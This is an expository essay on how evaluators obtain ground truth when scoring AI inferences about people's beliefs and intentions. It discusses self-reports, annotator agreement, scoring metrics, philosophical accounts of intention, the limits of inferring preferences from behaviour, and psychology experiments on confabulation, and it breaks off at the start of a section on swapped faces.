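# Where ground truth comes from when grading AI inferences about human intentions

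## What it takes to score a guess about someone's intentions

Many AI systems now infer what a person believes, wants or plans to do. To measure how often they are right, an evaluator has to compare their inferences with a record of what the person believed or intended, called the *ground truth*. No instrument measures intentions directly, so evaluators rely on substitutes: the person's own account, a state of mind that an experimenter fixed in advance, agreement among outside judges, or what the person does next. An AI can score well against one of these substitutes and badly against another.

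Builders of assistants have the most immediate use for such scores, because their software acts on what it infers. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches a person's screen and writes down statements about that person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the program notes a friend's wedding invitation with confidence 1.0, and notes with confidence 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. An assistant built on the program went on to find the paper's first author a place to rent one. Anyone looking at the screen could have confirmed the invitation, but confirming the need for a suit would have taken some knowledge of the author's wardrobe and wishes.

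Researchers on machine social reasoning also need the scores. They study whether AI has a *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute mental states to others and reason from them. *MindZero* (2026), for instance, trains a model to infer a user's beliefs and goals from a sequence of actions. The problem is harder for designers of safety filters, because a worried parent and a would-be poisoner may type the same question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas. Refusing the parent and helping the poisoner are different kinds of error, and the designer cannot count either without knowing what each person wanted.

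Arithmetic is much easier to grade than a guess about someone's intentions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems for which the grader checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. Anyone who doubts the stored answer can work the problem again. Photograph labels are less reliable because people make mistakes, but a second person can check a label by looking at the same picture. Nobody can check another person's thoughts by looking at them. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, review experiments on how well people read one another. They note that researchers can check a judgement of someone's personality against other tests or reports from people who know them. For passing thoughts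 and feelings, they argue, the criterion has to come, "more or less by necessity", from the person who has them. That person may forget, distort the truth or be mistaken, and some philosophers doubt that there is always a determinate intention to report.

More data about the person does not necessarily help. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), Ding, Zelazny and colleagues gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents and had the models predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires. The models did best on things that happen in messages, such as insults and talk about mental health. They often misjudged social support by taking a kind message as a sign that its recipient felt supported, when the recipient's answers indicated otherwise.

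### What an inference can be about

Suppose a person looks at flights to Lisbon, closes the page and messages a friend. An AI infers that the person intends to visit Lisbon this spring. It could also have inferred a belief, a goal, a motive or a cause from the same three events, and each of those would need its own answer key.

A *belief* is the attitude a person has when they "take something to be the case or regard it as true" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The person may believe that fares rise after Easter without thinking about it while scrolling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true or false, from desires, which are satisfied or unsatisfied. An evaluator scoring an inference about a belief has to ignore whether the belief is true. If the AI infers that the person thinks fares rise after Easter, and the person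 does think so, the inference is correct even if fares actually fall.

A *goal* is an outcome that a person's action aims at, such as seeing a friend who lives in Lisbon. An *intention* is narrower. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) proposes three criteria by which ordinary people tell intentions from desires. First, people can want anything, including world peace, but they intend only their own actions or what those actions directly control. Second, people typically weigh their desires when they deliberate, and form an intention as a result. Third, an intention carries a commitment to act that a desire lacks. In a sample of newspaper and magazine sentences, verbs of intention (intend, plan, decide) referred to the subject's own conduct in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for verbs of desire (want, wish, hope).

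Malle and Knobe open with the example of Brian, who talks to friends about marrying Lisa, writes about it in his diary and glows when the subject comes up. Lisa still cannot tell whether he has decided to propose or only wishes to. Similarly, everything the AI saw the person looking at flights do fits a wish as well as a decision. In one of Malle and Knobe's experiments, students chose a verb for a sentence about Carl and a large charity donation. When the sentence presented the donation as the result of Carl's reasoning, 97% chose a verb of intention, compared with 43% when Carl still knew little about charities. The donation was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the evidence about where Carl stood in his deliberation, and a browsing log contains little evidence of that kind.

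The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes between intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. This distinction matters for how an inference is worded, because someone can intentionally open a page of fares, with the intention of learning the price, without having any plans for the spring. Even when a plan exists, preparing for an action differs from beginning it, as buying flour and eggs differs from turning on the oven, and looking at flights is at most preparation.

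A *motive* is what moves a person towards the goal, often an emotion such as homesickness or boredom. The *cause* of an action is whatever produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the case of Othello to separate several of these concepts. He desires to kill Desdemona, his goal is to redress a betrayal, and his motive is jealousy. The consideration he acts on is her infidelity, which never happened. The fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reasons, meaning a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, explain an action because they cause it. Other causes may never enter the person's reasoning. If an advertisement seen that morning sent someone to the flights page, they may not remember it, and then they could not confirm an AI's correct guess about it.

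*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that AI systems keep explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and knowledge, and treat behaviour as evidence for them. Evaluators need to do the same, because an AI can be right that someone wants to see a friend in Lisbon even if that person doesn't intend to visit Lisbon this spring.

### Four answer keys for one inference

Four kinds of record can serve as the key. A *self-report* is the person's own statement of what they believed, wanted or intended. It is an *independent report* if the person gives it without seeing the AI's inference, and an *endorsement rating* if they see the inference and say whether it is right. The second kind is a state of mind that the test's designer fixes beforehand, either by writing a story in which a character has a certain belief or goal (a *stipulated state*) or by giving a real participant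 something to achieve (an *assigned goal*). *Annotator consensus* is the label that most outside judges of a text, image or recording agree on. *Behavioural validation* scores the inference by whether the person's later actions fit it.

These can yield four different verdicts on the Lisbon inference. Suppose the browsing took place in a study, where the experimenter had told the participant to find out what a weekend in Lisbon costs in April and send the price to a friend. Judged by the assigned goal, the inference is wrong. If five outsiders see only a recording of the screen, most of them might write "planning a trip", which would make it right. That evening the participant says that the fares were tempting and a visit would be lovely, but that nothing is decided. A grader who allows partial credit would probably call the inference half right. Later behaviour can't be used to grade it until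 the spring is over, and even then the absence of a trip would fit a plan dropped in March as well as no plan at all.

Some of this disagreement comes from error, but much of it arises because the four records capture different things. The assigned goal shows what the participant was told to do, but not the temptation that grew while they were doing it. *RealCompanion* (2026) makes a related complaint about tests in which a program plays the user: "a simulated user wants what it was told to want." Such a test has a clear answer key, but it includes no intentions that a user formed independently.

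### Reliability and validity

A measure's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how consistently it gives the same answer across judges or occasions. *Validity* is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. If the five outsiders watch the recording again next month and give the same labels, their labels are reliable. But those labels may all be wrong about the participant, because the recording left out the experimenter's instruction.

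Reliability matters as much for the AI's inferences as for the answer key. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models, all since superseded, repeatedly rate the same call-centre conversations on measures of the speaker's state. Only 31 of 213 measures met their criteria for stability. When scores for the same recording differ between runs, the caller hasn't changed, so a system that adapts to each new score is partly adapting to noise. Some measures that were unstable for individual calls were stable in aggregate, and the paper recommends keeping those for later analysis. The 31 stable measures may still be inaccurate, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

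Evaluators often don't check whether their tests are valid. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to. Coco, a desktop assistant built by Shao, Bian and colleagues in *Deep Personalization* (2026), shows how a score can differ from what an evaluator wants to measure. Every few seconds, Coco writes down the user's likely immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. It then learns from the user's reaction, which is scored 1 if the user engages with the offer and 0 if the user rejects it. This score is a sensible measure of whether the offer was welcome, but a much weaker measure of whether Coco had the goal right, because people accept useful help that rests on a wrong guess and, when they are busy, dismiss help that rests on a correct one.

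### Turning matches into a score

Someone has to decide whether each inference matches the answer key, and with free text this is often a judgement call. *DialToM* (2026) compares an AI's inference with a human's on a scale from 0 to 3. Two statements with the same core claim get 3. Statements that agree in direction, but with one broader or narrower than the other, get 2. Statements on the same topic with different claims get 1, and a contradiction or complete mismatch gets 0. The pair "would like to see Lisbon some day" and "intends to visit Lisbon this spring" could plausibly get a 2 or a 1.

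Yes-or-no questions are simpler. The invented counts below cover 100 people who looked at flights. The answer key records whether each intended to travel.

| | Key: intended to travel | Key: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inferred an intention | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| AI inferred none | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the AI and the key agree, here (12 + 72) / 100, or 84%. An AI that never infers an intention would score 80% on the same people. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the intention being inferred gets rarer. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a dataset in which one category makes up 95% of the examples, so always guessing that category is 95% accurate. If one request in a thousand has a harmful purpose, a safety filter that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate.

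The *F1 score* measures performance on one category, here the intentions. It combines precision, the share of inferred intentions that were real (12 of 20, or 0.60), with recall, the share of real intentions that the AI found (also 12 of 20). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.60. The AI that never infers an intention gets 0. F1 does not count the 72 people for whom the AI correctly inferred no intention. It also depends on which category the evaluator picks. For "no intention", the same table gives 0.90.

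*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The AI inferred an intention for 20% of people, and the key also records one for 20%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on an intention in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and on its absence in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, or 68% in total. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could take, which here is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The AI and the key disagree in 16% of cases, half the 32% expected by chance. An AI that gives the same answer for everyone gets a kappa of 0, whichever answer it gives.

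Researchers also use kappa to compare two human judges. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces with 85% agreement, an F1 of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.69. Kappa describes the reliability of the labels when it compares two judges, but the AI's performance when it compares an AI with an answer key, so readers need to know whose answers were compared to interpret it.

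The 80% problem also affects numerical ratings. One questionnaire in the study by Ding and colleagues measured how much the adolescents compared themselves with others. With one method of retrieving messages, the models' predictions scored 83.3% for closeness, where 100% is an exact match. They scored this high because they were near the middle, where most of the adolescents' actual scores were. But the correlation between predicted and actual scores was −0.14, so the predictions were no use for telling which adolescents compared themselves with others more.

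All these formulas treat the key as correct. If an evaluator relabelled the 100 people in the table by annotator consensus instead of self-report, some would switch columns, and accuracy, F1 and kappa could all change even if the AI's inferences stayed the same. Statistical methods can correct for errors in a key, but they require some estimate of how often the key is wrong.

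## Whether there is a single true answer to record

An answer key for intentions can be wrong only if a right answer exists. It is easy to accept that one exists when someone fills a kettle, but harder when someone looks at flights to Lisbon in a vague mood. Philosophers disagree about what would make one description of that person's mind the true one. Their views also lead to different conclusions about which record should prevail when the person's own account, the annotators' judgments and the person's later conduct conflict.

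### Knowing an intention without looking

Elizabeth Anscombe observed in *Intention* (1957) that people can usually say what they are doing without looking, much as they can tell with their eyes shut whether a knee is bent. She called this *non-observational* knowledge. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that", and the action was then not intentional under that description. It still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", so an answer key needs to allow for intentional actions that have no further purpose.

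Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he should correct the list, but the shopper has no reason to change his, because the mistake is in the basket. An AI that watches a person's screen is in the detective's position, and the person is in the shopper's.

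On this view, a sincere self-report settles what a person intends because the person is not estimating it from evidence, but that authority has limits. Anscombe rejected the idea that to learn a man's intentions we must look "into the contents of his mind, and only into these", as a passage in Holton's lecture notes on the book puts it. She started from what people do, since a true description of someone's action is often a true description of what they intend. She also held that a person cannot be doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it will not do so. If a participant claims to be checking fares in order to visit Lisbon, but agrees that checking them could not help bring about a visit, an evaluator has grounds to doubt the claim.

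In *Knowing Achievements*, Stathopoulos quotes and tries to answer the most influential counterexample, which comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies. The writer doesn't know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, the writer is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Stathopoulos replies that making ten copies is an achievement, like winning a race, and that someone is doing it only if they will succeed. One could then say that achievements are never intentional, and that the writer intentionally presses hard, which may produce ten copies. This view has a serious drawback, since most people would say that the writer made the copies on purpose.

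The counterexample matters little for grading, though, because the writer is unsure of the result but quite sure of what they are trying to produce. Similarly, someone who says "I'm booking a flight" after the payment has silently failed is wrong about the action but right about the intention. In *How We Know What We're Doing*, Paul accepts that people know their actions without observation but gives a different explanation, which is that they infer what they are doing from what they intend. That leaves open how they know what they intend.

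### Reading one's own mind

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive…*, argues that people work out their own thoughts with the same mental faculty they use to interpret other people. They also use the same general kind of evidence: what they see themselves do and hear themselves say. They have some private evidence too, such as inner speech, mental images and feelings. They interpret themselves so fast that they never notice doing it. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, allows that people observe their own mental images directly. So a person may know for certain that they pictured a street in Lisbon, but still have to interpret whether the picture was part of a plan or a daydream.

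Carruthers's main evidence comes from experiments in which people sincerely misdescribe their own attitudes. In a typical one, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Afterwards, those who think they chose freely to write it report less opposition. Carruthers doubts that they have changed their minds. If the experimenter first gives them another way to feel better about the essay, such as calling the issue unimportant, they use it and still report their old opposition. On his account, students say whatever makes them feel better, hear themselves say it, and take it to be what they think.

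In a discussion published with the essay, the philosopher Dominic Murphy objects that the students may really have changed their minds, for a poor reason, and then reported the new opinion correctly, though they would be wrong about why they held it. Carruthers replies that the question would then have to erase one belief and create another, and that nobody has described a mechanism for this. The reply has some force, but people do sometimes make up their minds because someone asks. Georges Rey objects that a person lying awake, with an advertising jingle and images of Paris going round in their head, can be confident that they are savouring the prospect of Paris, though there is almost no behaviour to interpret. Carruthers replies that we can hear hope or fear in a friend's words over the telephone, and that inner speech gives us as much to go on, but the person in Rey's example has only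 the jingle and the images.

If Carruthers is right, there is still a fact about what the student thinks of tuition fees, but the student's own report is only evidence of it. No record is automatically authoritative, and an observer with better evidence could overrule the student. Carruthers accepts that people's reports about their attitudes are generally reliable, but he calls it an open empirical question whether people are more accurate about themselves than about others. An evaluator needs that comparison to choose between self-report and annotators.

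His theory also implies that people will misread themselves when they meet the sort of cues that would mislead an onlooker, which complicates combining the two keys. Suppose someone spends an evening idly clicking through beach photographs, and this leads five annotators to write "planning a trip". It might lead the person to say the same. The two keys would then agree because they share an error, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

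### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Carruthers and his critics all assume that the attitude exists before anyone identifies it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) questions what it means for a belief to exist. He wants belief to be objective, but he thinks the objective fact is a pattern of behaviour that is visible only to someone using a particular method of prediction. His view differs both from the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at, and from the view that it is like having style, where the answer depends on who is judging.

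Dennett calls his method of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats the person as a rational agent and works out which beliefs they ought to have, given what they have been exposed to, and which desires they ought to have. The predictor then expects the person to act to further those desires, given those beliefs. According to Dennett, a person believes something if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts their behaviour.

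This looks too generous, because we can perfectly predict a lectern's behaviour by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that the supposition predicts nothing we did not already know. Robert Nozick's objection is harder to answer. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords without mentioning beliefs. To them we would be like thermostats, and our beliefs would seem to exist only for less intelligent observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. The broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless different movements and had the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what those movements have in common.

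A program that predicts a user's next click from click statistics resembles one of these Martians, because it can score well without having identified a goal. To show that it has identified the right goal, it would need to predict what the user does when the usual way of reaching that goal is unavailable, for example whether they look at trains when the flights are full.

Dennett's view therefore favours behavioural validation, if it covers a wide range of behaviour. Self-report is also evidence about the pattern, and he calls a person's freely given word "the very best of evidence". But when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the pattern can be broken, and Dennett says there is "no fact of the matter" about exactly what they believe. Someone who holds the virus view would reply that there is a fact and the method has failed to find it. If Dennett is right, the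 correct entry in the answer key is sometimes a blank, and an AI that gives a confident answer either way in those cases should get no credit.

### Questions with several answers, or none yet

Even if we don't accept Dennett's theory, some cases do not fit an answer key with one entry per person. People often act from mixed motives. Someone may look at Lisbon flights because a friend lives there and because it has been a bad week at work. If the key allows only one motive, an AI that names the other loses a point for a correct inference. Allowing two motives solves that problem but doesn't settle which mattered more. There may be no settled answer to whether the person would have looked if the friend had moved to Oslo, yet almost everybody will give a "main reason" if asked for one on a questionnaire.

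Anscombe adds that many motives are not aims. Someone who acts out of revenge is responding to something that has already happened, and saying that someone acted out of friendship interprets the action rather than naming a result they wanted. "Out of friendship" and "to get some sun" can both be true of the same search without being rival answers to the same item in the answer key.

Asking can also create the intention that the evaluator wanted to measure. In Dennett's example, a customer asks for baked beans, and the waiter says "Yes sir. How many?" The customer had no number in mind. To put a wish into words, people often have to make it more specific than it was, and once they have stated it, they have a stake in getting exactly that. Similarly, someone who was idly browsing may decide to visit Lisbon this spring when asked whether they intend to. Their yes is sincere and true, but it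 describes their mind after the question, while the AI's inference was about their mind before it.

Endorsement ratings are especially vulnerable to this problem because the AI's wording supplies the precision. An open question asked beforehand ("What were you doing just now?") gives the person less wording to adopt, but they still have to put into words what may have been only a mood. Later behaviour does not reveal the problem either. A person who said yes to the AI's inference may go on to book the flight, and then self-report and behavioural validation both confirm an intention that did not exist when the AI made the inference.

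Goals can also be described at different levels. Anscombe imagines a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing a house's water supply and, because someone has contaminated the source, poisoning the inhabitants. If he means to poison them, each description after the first gives his purpose in doing what the one before it describes, and the last gives his purpose in doing all of it. A person on a travel site may likewise be setting a date filter, comparing prices, looking for an affordable weekend and planning a holiday.

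If the answer key reads "plan a holiday" and the AI says "compare prices", both are right. The AI would still score 2 on the 0-to-3 scale in *DialToM* because its answer is narrower. This penalizes it for stopping at a different step in the chain of answers to "Why?". An evaluator could avoid this by recording the whole chain and accepting any step in it, or by stating in advance which step the AI has to name.

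However, the chain has to end where the person's own purposes end. Anscombe's man might know about the poison but say that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By her criteria, he is then not poisoning anyone intentionally, although he knows that he is poisoning them. Similarly, someone who checks fares for a colleague knows that the colleague is planning a holiday but is not planning one themselves. Their screen may look the same as the screen of someone who is, so the evaluator has to rely on the person's word, and someone in the position of Anscombe's man has good reason to lie.

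### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to avoid these difficulties. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI infers what someone wants from what they do, and they describe a person by two components. The *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

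The proof assumes the best case for the observer, who already knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that have not come up. Suppose someone opens cheap fares to Lisbon and closes expensive ones. Let R be 1 for whatever this person does and 0 for the alternative.

| Situation | Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fare | Open it (what the person does) | 1 | −1 |
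| Cheap fare | Close it | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive fare | Open it | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive fare | Close it (what the person does) | 1 | −1 |

A *maximiser* with reward function R picks the action with the higher reward, opening the cheap fare and closing the expensive one. A *minimiser* with reward function −R picks the action with the lower reward, −1 instead of 0, and so does exactly the same things, even though this person wants them least. A *creature of habit* has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that ignores rewards and follows the rule "open cheap fares, close expensive ones". In symbols, if g is the planner that maximises, −g the planner that minimises and h the planner that follows the habit, then g(R) = (−g)(−R) = h(0) = π.

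Since the three behave the same way in every situation, no further observation can tell them apart. Every reward function fits every policy, because one can always pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces that policy. To help, an assistant would have to treat the three people differently, by finding more cheap fares for the maximiser and hiding them from the minimiser. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

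Scientists choosing among hypotheses that fit the evidence usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. The three pairs above come close to that minimum, because each is the policy plus a few lines of code. A realistic account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what the person will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three unrealistic pairs over the realistic account.

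A preference for shorter accounts also cannot distinguish a person's real goals from their exact opposites. Negating both the realistic planner and the realistic reward function gives a rival account of almost the same length that produces the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, and prove that the three caricatures are close to the minimum length, for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express operations such as negation briefly. They conjecture that the realistic account is longer than the caricatures, citing the number of biases it would have to describe and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

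People reject the minimiser because they assume that others mostly act towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning a belief about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. Dennett's method contains several. The predictor attributes the desires a person ought to have, and starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward. These assumptions help explain why Dennett thinks equally good rival interpretations of a person are a negligible problem in practice. He compares them to two unrelated solutions of the same cipher, which become less likely as the message gets longer. But a longer message helps a code-breaker only if the code-breaker assumes that the original message made sense.

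Even if we assume people are rational, the same action can be evidence for opposite goals. In the paper's example, Alice holds a full house at poker, which only four tens would beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand would help to show which goal she has, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people this way.

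Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes *noisy rationality*, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. This rules out people who aim for the worst outcome or act only from habit, but real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose someone opens the flights page every evening and never books. Under noisy rationality, the explanation is that they enjoy looking and don't much want to go. If the model allows for procrastination, they may want to go very badly. Researchers have built models that estimate a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, but the results depend on having chosen the right biases to model.

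Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways around their result. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because one can rewrite the caricatures to run quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three caricatures but should let in others that divide the complexity differently. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard to carry out and wrongly equates human goals with what evolution selected for. They are more hopeful about a 2019 method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic errors. This method still assumes that real planning is not too far from noisy rationality, but that is a much weaker assumption than noisy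 rationality itself.

If the person who never books tells us whether they want to go, their statement is one more action in this framework, and an evaluator who relies on it assumes that people know what they want and usually say so. Annotators also bring assumptions, and may agree because they share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of survey questions changes.

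## Experiments in which people misreport their own reasons

Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people give accounts of themselves that cannot be true. They usually concluded that people lack self-knowledge, but in some of the best-known experiments, many participants may have known the truth and not said so.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

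The preference for items on the right may not be general. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later experiments, with goods such as highlighter pens and chewing gum, in which people favoured the middle. But the stockings were identical, so a difference in quality cannot explain which ones people chose.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight prompts, memorising related pairs raised the share giving the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide". When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that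 the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some words, far more students claimed to have been influenced than the pairs could have influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who seem to be looking inward are judging what would plausibly cause such a response. When asked why they enjoyed a party, people say they liked the others there, because that is why people generally enjoy parties. Their reports are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. The theory also predicts that people will credit plausible causes that had no effect. In one experiment, students read a passage from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Of the students whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description added to the emotional impact, but students whose version left it out found the passage just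 as moving.

This theory concerns mental *processes*, meaning how one state leads to another. Nisbett and Wilson contrast these with mental *contents*, such as what a person is attending to, feeling or planning, and accept that people know their own mental contents better than any observer does. The shoppers knew they were looking for the best pair and which pair they had picked, but not what had made it look best. Likewise, someone looking at flights to Lisbon could be right about having no plans to go but wrong about what brought them to the page. So the stocking study counts against self-reports of causes and motives much more than against those of goals and intentions. However, Nisbett and Wilson assumed, without testing it, that people know their own plans.

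*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that even this reading goes too far, because it confuses the decision process with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could know that they compared the pairs and chose one, and be unaware only of what influenced the outcome of the comparison.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, raise the related objection that the data may reflect *demand characteristics*, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects of them.

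### Whether participants know more than outsiders

If people explain themselves by applying common knowledge, outsiders with the same knowledge should explain them equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, was academically outstanding, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file read one-line descriptions of the details and predicted their effects.

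The actual effect of a detail was the difference in average rating between readers whose file included it and readers whose file did not. A correlation of 1 would mean that reported and actual effects rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
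| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic success is supposed to count, and the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. If people's explanations never pass that test, an evaluator learns no more about why someone did something by asking that person than by asking a stranger.

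The experiment is too coarse to establish this. Each correlation rests on five details and compares group averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader knew how it had affected them. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero, so the results would not show the readers' self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each person's account with that same person's choices.

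Adair and Spinner point out that agreement between readers and outsiders is also ambiguous, because the readers might have introspected and the outsiders might have reasoned from common knowledge, yet both reached the same answer. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how such difficulties stalled this kind of research. In 1987 the psychologist Peter White called the original proposal "at present untestable", because nobody could tell how much of any report came from introspection.

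### Catching one person in one false report

To go beyond group averages, an experimenter has to know what led to a particular person's choice. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga could know this with patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In his best-known example, he showed a picture of a chicken's foot to the half of a patient's brain that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient's left hand, which that other half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient replied that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half that controls speech had no information about the snow, so it produced a reason from the information it had. This is *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own choice or reasons. The case shows that a fluent explanation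 can come from a part of the brain that was not involved in the choice, but it does not show how often people with intact brains confabulate.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, looked for an independent record of attention in the brain activity of 30 healthy people. Each participant saw overlaid, half-transparent images of a face and a spiral, and attended to whichever they liked for five seconds. The images faded in and out of visual noise at the same rate but at opposite moments. Scalp electrodes picked up which rhythm the brain was following more closely, and a computer used this to infer which image the person was attending to. The screen then displayed the image the computer had identified, except on a quarter of the trials, when it displayed the other one. Participants then reported which image they had attended to and how confident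 they were.

Their reports matched the computer's reading 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback, even though the experimenters had warned them that the feedback could be deceptive. This extends the case against self-report beyond the stocking experiment, because the focus of attention is one of the mental contents that Nisbett and Wilson thought people knew.

However, when the experimenters told participants which image to attend to, the computer identified it correctly only 78% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, the supposedly false feedback was true, and a participant who reported correctly was counted as confabulating. We can correct for this if we assume that the computer was equally accurate in the main experiment and that its errors were unrelated to the reports. Let *a* be the share of correct reports when the feedback was actually true, and *b* the share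 when it was actually false. Then 0.71 = 0.78*a* + 0.22(1 − *b*) and 0.57 = 0.78*b* + 0.22(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.82 and *b* = 0.68. On these assumptions, false feedback still lowers the share of correct reports by 14 percentage points, but about a third of the reports that followed it were wrong, instead of the 43% in the raw figures.

Asking people how sure they were would have helped an evaluator discard bad reports only after true feedback, when confident reports matched the computer 80% of the time and hesitant ones 58%. After false feedback, confident reports matched less often than hesitant ones (46% versus 66%). In some of the confident mismatches, the computer must have been wrong and the person right. Rebouillat and colleagues also found that confident mismatches went with weak and variable brain signals, which suggests that people rely on outside cues most when their own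 preference is weak.

### Swapped faces

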